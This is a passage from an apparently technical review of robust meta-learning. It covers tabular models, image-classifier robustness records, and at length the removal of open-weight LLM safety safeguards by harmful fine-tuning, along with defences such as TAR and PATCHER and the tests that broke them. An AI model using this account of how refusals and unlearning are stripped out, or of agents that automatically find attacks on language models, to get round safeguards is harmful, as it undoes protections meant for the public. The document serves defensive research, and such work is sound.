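Fine-tuning the weights adds between 0.3 and 10.2 points of robust accuracy, far less than changing the context does. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the theory requires adversarial pretraining across many tasks, and Djilani and colleagues fine-tuned on one data set at a time, for at most 20 epochs and with a very low learning rate.

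The gains from the attacked context seem real, but the reported figures are probably too high. On the phishing data, the gradient part of CAA lowers the defended TabPFNv2's accuracy only from 96.2% to 96.1%, while the search lowers it to 69.4%, which suggests gradient masking. The search ran for 100 iterations, and on the undefended models, raising the number from 50 to 200 more than halved robust accuracy on the same data. With a context built against the gradient attack alone, TabPFNv2 kept 94.7% accuracy under that attack but only 25.9% under CAA, which is almost the same as its accuracy under CAA with no defence.

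Another problem with scoring only positive rows is that a model that always answers "positive" gets 100%. The attacked context does not seem to raise scores this way, because the share of positive predictions that are correct fell by less than three points on clean data. After adversarial training, however, TabNet scored 98.4% on the clean hospital data and 0% on the clean credit data, so it seemed to give nearly every row in each data set the same answer. The table's last row, which shows the best adversarially trained conventional network for each data set, therefore leaves out TabNet.

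Two other projects use the word "adversarial" for a different kind of pretraining. In *Zero-shot Meta-learning for Tabular Prediction Tasks with Adversarially Pre-trained Transformer*, Wu and Bergman (2025) let an adversary choose the transformer's synthetic training tables so that they stay difficult. In *RAD-TFM*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026) look for tables on which the transformer does much worse than the best of several conventional models. This comparison helps them avoid tables that no model could learn. Both methods improve clean performance, but neither perturbs a query row.

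They do suggest how to test the theory on practical models. Peroni and colleagues improved TabPFN with fewer than 100,000 additional synthetic tables, less than 0.1% of the number in its original pretraining. Adding a 10-step attack on the query rows to a run of that size would require about 11 times as many gradient computations, so a first experiment on robust pretraining across many tables could still take far less compute than pretraining from scratch.

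## The same objective when the attack is fine-tuning

An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain the model instead of tampering with its inputs. This is a particular concern for open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and modify. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from them (unlearning). A short run of further training, or fine-tuning, can undo either safeguard.

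Tamper-resistance training applies robust meta-learning to this threat. As in MAML, the meta-parameters φ are starting weights, in this case the weights the developer releases. The inner loop is a simulated fine-tuning attack, and the meta-loss measures how the model performs after that attack. The aim is to find weights from which harmful training makes little progress, rather than weights that a few steps of training turn into a good model, as in MAML.

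Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in 2023 on small language models, with a method called MLAC. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied the idea to Llama 3, a chat model with 8 billion weights, with a method called TAR.

### How TAR works

TAR starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, it trains the model's internal activations on hazardous text to point towards random vectors, with a fixed vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove by minimising

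$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[ L_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\phi)\big) \Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\phi)$$

where *a* is a simulated attack and *a*(φ) is the tampered model. The first term is low if the safeguard still works after the attack. The second preserves ordinary ability in the released model. It combines the usual loss for predicting harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

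In their experiments on dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer updates against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. They also scored the model at intermediate points, such as every fourth step, so one simulated attack served as several attacks of different lengths.

Differentiating through 64 updates of 8 billion weights would take too much memory. TAR instead writes the tampered weights as φ + Δ, where Δ is the total change the attack makes, and treats Δ as a constant. It computes the gradient of the outer loss at φ + Δ and applies it directly to φ. For fine-tuning attacks, this straight-through approximation is the same as MAML's first-order approximation.

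Adversarial training also treats its perturbations as constants, but Danskin's theorem gives some justification for this because the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. The theorem does not apply to the fine-tuning attacker, which minimises a separate loss and stops after a set number of steps. The shortcut's error also grows with the length of the attack. In the earlier example with constant curvature, only about 0.1% of the starting weights' influence would remain after 64 steps.

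### Why TAR does not simply negate the attacker's loss

The attacker lowers the cross-entropy loss on harmful text, so an obvious outer loss is the negative of that cross-entropy, which MLAC used. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make training diverge, since cross-entropy has no upper limit. The model also learned to produce a huge loss in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which the loss fell and stayed low.

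A high starting loss gives little protection, as a simple example shows. Suppose the attacker's loss is quadratic in one weight, and each step multiplies the weight's distance from the attacker's optimum by 0.9. Raising the starting loss a hundredfold adds only 22 steps to the attack. If the attacker keeps the same settings, cutting the curvature to a tenth means that reducing the loss by any given proportion takes about ten times as many steps.

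For dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore maximises the tampered model's entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when every token has the same probability. For Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, this maximum is about 11.8, and the attacker's cross-entropy is then also about 11.8 whatever the text. With this outer loss, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated run.

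For refusals, the outer loss is direct preference optimisation, which developers commonly use to train models on preferences. It rewards the tampered model for favouring a refusal over a harmful answer.

### TAR's results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, on which random guessing scores 25%. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with LLMU, the earlier unlearning method that best resisted the attacks. "Other subjects" is accuracy before any attack on unrelated questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

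| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| LLMU, before / after attacks | 29.9 / 61.3 | 30.1 / 44.3 | 27.6 / 41.3 |
| TAR, before / after attacks | 28.1 / 35.2 | 28.4 / 27.1 | 23.6 / 28.6 |
| Other subjects, no safeguard | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Other subjects, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, TAR's average score is close to what guessing would give in two of the three areas, although TAR lowers scores on other subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 points. But the averages include attacks that succeeded, and a real attacker needs only one that works. TAR's objective has the same weakness, since it minimises an average over simulated attacks, while adversarial training aims at the worst perturbation for each input.

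Both stages contributed to the result. With the initial safeguard alone, accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% after them. With tamper-resistance training alone, it was 47.3% before and 35.5% after, so the released model would still have answered many of the questions correctly without any tampering.

Some resistance carried over to attacks much longer than the simulated 64 steps, and it lasted longer as the simulated attacks grew from 8 steps to 64. Adding one more kind of simulated attack lowered the average biosecurity score after attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the score after that kind of attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows that a developer can fix a known weakness, but omitting a kind of attack can leave a large gap.

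Harmless fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only two points. The results for refusals were much weaker. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the original model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score before tampering from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

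### Independent evaluations

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR's published biosecurity model using only fine-tuning attacks, as its threat model specified. They could reproduce the original figures, but results varied widely between runs of the same attack. When they repeated three of the original attacks, the most successful run of each raised the model's score above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's. The protection also failed under some attack settings the original tests had not covered. Tamirisa and colleagues then found a software fault that had made their test attacks too similar to the simulated ones. After correcting it, they reduced their claim from resistance to thousands of steps to consistent resistance for about 500. The table above gives the corrected results.

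Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed. The protected model's MMLU score fell from 65.7% to 55.0%, much as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported, but its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming. It often wrote nonsense, even when answering basic biology questions. TAR's retain term seems to have preserved the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions far better than its ability to write its own answers.

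They recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes, where a TL-15 safe has to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

Most attackers want a model that is still useful, so a fair test should also measure how much ability the attack destroys. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched over settings for nine kinds of attack and counted only tampered models that lost no more than a tenth of their score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. TAR's published model reduced the worst harmfulness rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 without the defence. Since the harmfulness rating also depends on how specific and convincing an answer is, part of the reduction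 may reflect a less capable model.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The defences did better against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and little harmful data. Booster, which simulates a single harmful step during training, cut harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07 after tuning. Such a defence could still help against accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning.

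Longer attacks are another problem. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted 15 defences by loss function and tested six, including Booster but not TAR, on four models. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful after extended fine-tuning than at release. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness ended between 0.515 and 0.527 for the six defences and at 0.528 with no defence. One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model, but the protected model started with much lower general ability than the unprotected version (0.425 against 0.664). Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defences mean little.

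### Longer simulated attacks

These results suggest that 64 simulated steps, let alone one, are too few. But a method that simulates a new attack for every outer update soon becomes too slow as the attacks get longer. PATCHER, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces, runs a 300-step attack, stores the change in the weights δ, and reuses it for 1,000 defence updates. Each update minimises

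$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{safe}}(\phi + \delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{safe}}(\phi)$$

where *L*_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. Fifteen rounds need 4,500 attack steps in total. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 updates would need 4.5 million.

The paper derives a bound on the relative error of the outer gradient. One part of the bound grows with the difference in length between simulated and real attacks, which supports using longer simulations. Another part grows with the length of the real attack and remains even when the lengths match, because PATCHER, like TAR, ignores how the attack's path depends on φ. The proof assumes plain gradient descent with a small step size, while the experiments use AdamW.

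The main experiments ran a 2,000-step attack on a model with 1.5 billion weights. The table shows how often the tampered model gave harmful answers to AdvBench, a standard set of prompts.

| Source of the attacker's harmful data | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used in the simulation | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

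PATCHER helps most when the attacker's data resemble the simulated data, and on Toxic-DPO it makes little difference. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps greatly improved the defence, but further increases helped less. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training and 2.5 for TAR. In the same tests, TAR's result on the first row was 91.2%, worse than with no special defence, so that version was probably badly tuned for the task and is a poor baseline.

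An experiment on image models isolates the effect of the attack's length more clearly. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) trained an image generator to spoil its edits of pictures that their owners had marked with a small protective perturbation, then simulated attempts to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning. One version used only three to five simulated steps, and the other started those steps from the stored result of a much longer attack. Both versions protected images about equally well before tampering. The short version's protection failed within one pass through the attacker's data, while the long version's lasted for all 20 passes tested.

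The longer simulation also made the model worse at reproducing ordinary images. Its fidelity was 25.7 decibels, compared with 30.9 without simulated attacks, or about 3.3 times the squared error. A second run kept less of the protection, and none of the tested attacks targeted the defence itself. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a delay for an attacker with one consumer graphics card, not as security.

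### Why training runs are harder to cover than small perturbations

Much of robust meta-learning for input attacks also applies to fine-tuning attacks. The outer loop simulates an attack, holds its result fixed and updates φ, and it can over-specialise to that attack. Greater resistance usually reduces ordinary performance somewhat, and a convincing test needs attacks not included in training. But the attacker now runs the inner loop, which the developer controls in adversarial querying, and the attacker can choose a different learning algorithm after the weights are public.

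An input attack also has a clear boundary, and Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from many starting points within it. Each further step of fine-tuning can move the weights farther from where they began, with no such boundary to stop them.

Perturbation limits are also nested, so a model that resists every attack within a larger limit resists every attack within a smaller one. Training runs have no comparable order, and a model that resists one run of 1,000 steps may still fail against a different run of 100 steps.

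*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines a fine-tuning attack by the weights it trains, its optimizer, its rule for step sizes and any random sampling. For a given attack and data set, it measures resistance as the number of steps before the attacker's expected loss falls to a chosen level. Even a crude grid of six settings with five options each would give 15,625 attacks, compared with the 26 in TAR's tests, and the attacker can also vary the data. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that defenders usually do not know what those data will look like.

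*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, but that the best result in independent tests is several hundred. It suggests training against more varied attacks, but warns that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) establishes theoretical limits on defences that slow the attacker's training, and recommends research on cryptographic and architectural methods instead.

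Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered it from the pretraining data and simulated no attacks. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, far more than the 500 steps for which TAR's resistance was consistent, although the attacks and models differ. Filtering only keeps the model from learning dangerous information during pretraining, and the model can still use such information if someone supplies it in the prompt.

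## Comparison with hand-designed defences

The best results in robust image classification come from hand-designed defences. Most of these are versions of the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced, with larger networks and far more training images. Meta-learned methods have come close to hand-designed ones in a few comparisons on the same network and data, but researchers do not seem to have tried one at the scale that produced the best results.

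### The best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the CIFAR-10 model that ranks first on RobustBench, described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 73.7% at the standard limit of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place, but the leaderboard is out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on it from after 2024, and *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.0% for a vision transformer that RobustBench does not list.

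The table shows how CIFAR-10 results have improved. All rows except the last come from RobustBench. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, the first number is the network's depth and the second is its width.

| Year and method | Network | Additional images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019, TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
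| 2024, filtered training data | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 86.1% | 58.1% |
| 2023, better image generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025, Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The third row shows the best result on the RobustBench leaderboard without additional images. Huang and colleagues reported 61.1% for their redesigned residual network without additional images, but the leaderboard lists only a version that uses them.

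On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the best model in Bunzel's count has 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 78.8% on clean images. It uses MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. The 62.1% may be too high, because stronger attacks have cancelled the gains from MeanSparse on other data sets. Wang's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a much better result, about 71%, for a very large vision transformer adversarially trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of over a billion web images. That is 11.4 points above the previous record of about 59.6%.

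These models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on clean ImageNet images. For about half of the 186, Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published a clean-accuracy figure for the exact one.

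### Where the gains came from

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from generated data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images. Trained on the 50,000 images in the training set, it can produce millions of new labelled ones. This reduces robust overfitting because the classifier trains on each image only a few times.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of generated data by training one vision transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images for the same number of epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% with only real images to 94.4% with 90% generated images, and accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% to 73.8%. This gain of almost 17 points under attack is several times the 3.7 points that Huang and colleagues gained by redesigning the residual block.

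Larger networks and longer training added less. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% after 6,000. The larger one reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000. At the speed they report, the 10,000-epoch run would take about 43 hours on 128 of Google's TPU chips.

Some changes to the network also helped on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a small stack of convolutions. Together with changes to the training procedure, this significantly improved robustness.

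### Scaling laws and images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more compute could take this approach. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow, and *E* is the loss that remains however large they become. Both *B* and *E* also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

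The formula showed that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the previous record holder, with 267 million weights and the same training compute, reached 70.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues then used a larger budget, more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, to set their own record.

Extrapolating the formula suggests that even with perfect generated images, accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs. The extrapolation spans almost nine orders of magnitude and assumes one family of networks and one training recipe. A better learning algorithm could change the constants and exponents in the formula, which more compute alone cannot do. Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient algorithms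 and better architectures, which a robust outer loop would search for.

The ceiling near 90% may partly reflect the benchmark. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Their average accuracy over the whole test set was 90.5%, assuming that people would classify all the remaining images correctly. They also misclassified more than a tenth of these images before the attack, so the perturbations do not explain all their mistakes.

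The study included GPT-4 as a fourth participant. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object, while others seemed to show an object from a different class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

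The exact ceiling is uncertain because three researchers are a small sample and the attack targeted the network rather than them. People and robust networks may also classify images differently even when their scores are similar, a point that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes from a study of adversarially trained ImageNet models.

### Learned and hand-designed training on equal terms

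The records are a poor comparison for most meta-learned methods, which had no generated data and much less compute. RobustBench offers a fairer comparison with LAS-AT, in which a second network learns to choose the attack settings during adversarial training. The table compares LAS-AT with hand-designed training on the same two architectures, without additional images. The figures are the best known robust accuracy, which accounts for attacks stronger than AutoAttack.

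| Network and training method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, LAS-AT | 85.7% | 57.6% |
| WideResNet-70-16, tuned adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, LAS-AT | 85.0% | 56.3% |
| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial weight perturbation | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| WideResNet-34-10, training with larger perturbations | 85.3% | 58.0% |

The learned attack is half a point ahead on the larger network, a lead of about one standard error for a test on 10,000 images. On the smaller network, it ties with one hand-designed method and trails another by 1.8 points. The training budgets may differ, but these results show no general advantage for the learned attack.

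Results for the other learned components are harder to compare. BiLAW's best AutoAttack result, 53.6%, was measured on only 1,000 images. AdvRush's searched architecture reached 50.0%, against 43.2% for ResNet-18 with the same training. But *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) raised ResNet-18 to 50.5% with a hand-designed method that needs several times less compute than multi-step adversarial training. For ResNet-18, a better training recipe therefore improved robustness at least as much as replacing the architecture did.

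Learned optimizers and evolved losses have no published AutoAttack results on this benchmark. Published results do exist for networks trained on datasets optimised at 8/255, and those networks had almost no robustness. Few-shot learners and in-context transformers solve different tasks, so a 5-way score is a poor guide to how they would compare with a ten-class CIFAR-10 model.

### Pre-processing defences in few-shot learning

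In few-shot learning, Goldblum and colleagues directly compared adversarial querying with two defences that clean up an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

DefenseGAN uses a generative network trained on natural images. For each test image, it searches for the most similar image the generator can produce and passes that image to the classifier instead. If the generator can produce only natural-looking images, the replacement should not contain the perturbation. The super-resolution defence first removes noise with a wavelet filter, which discards small fine-scale variations, then restores detail with a network.

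The table gives results on 5-shot CIFAR-FS, all with the R2-D2 learner.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| Super-resolution | 35.2% | 23.0% |
| DefenseGAN | 35.2% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial querying | 69.3% | 44.8% |

Adversarial querying does far better on both measures, even though the pre-processing defences had an advantage. Goldblum and colleagues trained the generator and the super-resolution network on all the CIFAR-100 classes, including those used as new classes in the few-shot tests.

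DefenseGAN's main problem here is image quality. It keeps about 80% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 65% for adversarial querying, but its clean accuracy is so low that this hardly helps. The 80% may also be an overestimate if the attack did not account for the generator. Goldblum and colleagues cite attacks that had already broken the defence in its original setting. The clean figures for the two defences match to two decimal places, which could be a copying error.

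The comparison covers only two early defences, and image generators have improved much since. Tests of pre-processing defences have also become more demanding. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses AutoAttack and a 200-step PGD attack that averages the gradient over 20 random samples at each step. This PGD attack requires 4,000 gradients per image, compared with 20 for Goldblum and colleagues' standard attack.

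Hand-designed training compares better with meta-learning than hand-designed pre-processing does. In few-shot tests, ordinary adversarial training with Subramanya and Pirsiavash's calibrated head matched or beat the meta-learning method adversarial querying.

### Clune's argument for learned components

The general case for meta-learning rests partly on a recurring pattern in the history of machine learning, which Clune (2019) describes in *AI-GAs*. Researchers first try to program a system by hand. When that proves too hard, they design some components and let the machine learn how to use them. Eventually, with enough data and compute, they let the machine learn the whole system, and the result often performs better and adapts more easily to new problems.

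Clune's clearest example is computer vision. Early researchers wrote vision systems by hand. Later ones designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and trained a classifier on their outputs. From about 2012, neural networks learned the features as well. Clune expects other hand-designed parts of machine learning, including architectures, hyperparameters and learning algorithms, to be learned too. He makes this argument about machine learning in general, to support research on algorithms that could produce general AI.

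Some of the evidence on robustness fits this pattern. Adversarial training, which learns robust features, did much better than filtering images with wavelets. The largest recent gain on CIFAR-10 came from diffusion models, which are also learned. Wu and colleagues set their record with Lion, an optimizer found by an automated search over programs. Their smaller transformer reached 94.4% clean accuracy with Lion, but only 75.1% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older hand-designed method. However, they did not compare Lion with AdamW, the more usual choice for transformers, and on a wide residual network Lion improved robust accuracy by only 0.1 points over SGD.

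None of these successes involved an outer loop that scored models under attack. Developers train diffusion models to produce realistic images, and the search that found Lion used ordinary training tasks. Components optimised directly for robustness, such as LAS-AT's attack strategy and BiLAW's example weights, have brought smaller gains.

Architecture also fits the pattern less well than it did in 2019, when Clune could cite networks found by architecture search that held the records on CIFAR and ImageNet. The most robust networks on both data sets now have hand-designed architectures.

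Clune's prediction depends on sufficient data and compute, and most robust meta-learning experiments have used small networks and modest compute budgets, so these results do not refute it. But this condition also makes the prediction hard to test, because its supporters can attribute any failure to a lack of compute. A useful test would give both approaches the same generated data and the same total compute, including the compute used for the search.

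### The cost of an outer loop

Such a test would take a lot of computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a 10-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best model took more than 10²¹ operations, so an outer loop that trained 100 candidates at that scale would take over 10²³.

But searching for a good defence by hand also takes compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²² operations across all their experiments, which included hundreds of training runs. A research team effectively acts as the outer loop when it tries many settings and keeps the best, though teams seldom report the compute used for discarded runs alongside the final result.

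Researchers can also run the outer loop on small models and apply the results to large ones. The scaling laws show that this approach can work for choosing network and data set sizes. It is less certain to work for an update rule learned on small images.

The strongest argument for meta-learning is that a learning algorithm can be reused. Suppose a learned optimizer could produce robust models from clean training, using a ninth of the compute of adversarial training. Each model would save the equivalent of eight clean runs, so if meta-training took as much compute as 1,000 clean runs, the savings would offset it after 125 models. No published optimizer has achieved this. Ordinary adversarial training also allows reuse, since a robust feature extractor trained this way can serve many few-shot tasks.

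### Who chooses the threat model

An outer loop can automate the design of a defence, but a person still decides which attacks to consider, and that decision can matter more than the choice of defence. *Auto-ART* tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found a worst-case gap of 23.5 points, far larger than the differences between competing training methods.

Hand-designed defences have the same weakness. An outer loop at least makes it easy to change the score, for instance by including several kinds of attack. MultiRobustBench, which covers nine kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, ranks defences separately by average and worst-case performance. Someone still has to choose the attacks and decide which of these measures to use. Some robustness also carries over to attacks that are not part of the objective. The changes that Singh and colleagues made for L-infinity attacks on ImageNet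 helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks, which they had not used in training.

Invalid images, which an attack has changed so much that most people would reject the original label, complicate the choice further. They made up about 7% of the whole CIFAR-10 test set in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. An outer loop that scored models on these images would reward the models for giving the original label anyway. The problem grows as defences improve, because attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people as well. Removing these images from the score would help, but requires human judgement or a model that can imitate it.

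### When a fixed attack rewards the wrong defence

MeanSparse shows how easily a search that relies on one fixed attack could go wrong, even if that attack is AutoAttack. Its designers added it to networks already among the most robust on the RobustBench leaderboard, and AutoAttack measured an improvement each time. A stronger attack, which used a smooth substitute for the MeanSparse operation to compute gradients, measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack had. The first two rows below come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list and the last from its CIFAR-100 list.

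| Data and original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the modified network was slightly less robust than the original. An outer loop that relied on AutoAttack would have accepted MeanSparse every time. MeanSparse also ranks first on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's table, which orders models by their AutoAttack score.

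MeanSparse is a hand-designed defence, so the problem is not specific to meta-learning. Testing the final candidates with attacks that were not used in the search helps in either case, but only if the results are not used to guide further search.

### AI systems that search for attacks and defences

AI agents could take over some of this work, and published research has so far concentrated on attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write working attacks against published image defences. The task suits automation because the result is easy to check by running the attack and measuring the classifier's accuracy on the altered images. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could test and revise their own ideas found algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

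The closest parallel on the defending side is *RAISE* (2026), from a different field, which uses a language model to improve heuristics (programs that solve problems by practical rules). The outer loop keeps a population of programs, and the language model combines good ones or changes them. An inner loop searches near the original problem instances for new ones on which the programs do badly, and adds these to the test set, so the test becomes harder as the programs improve.

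RAISE scores each program by its average result on the current test set. Using the worst result matches the goal more closely, but it made the search unstable because a single unusual instance could determine which programs were kept. A search for image defences could avoid this problem by taking the worst attack on each image and then averaging over images, as robust accuracy does.

The same design could apply to classifiers, with a training program in place of the heuristic and a growing collection of attacks in place of the problem instances. Testing might then require more computation than training. A fast training method that computes two gradients per image needs about 10 million gradients for 100 epochs of CIFAR-10. AutoAttack uses around 7,400 model evaluations per image, or up to 74 million for the full test set. Testing on 1,000 images would reduce the maximum to 7.4 million, but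 the standard error would rise to about 1.6 points, three times the gap between LAS-AT and hand-designed training on the larger network.
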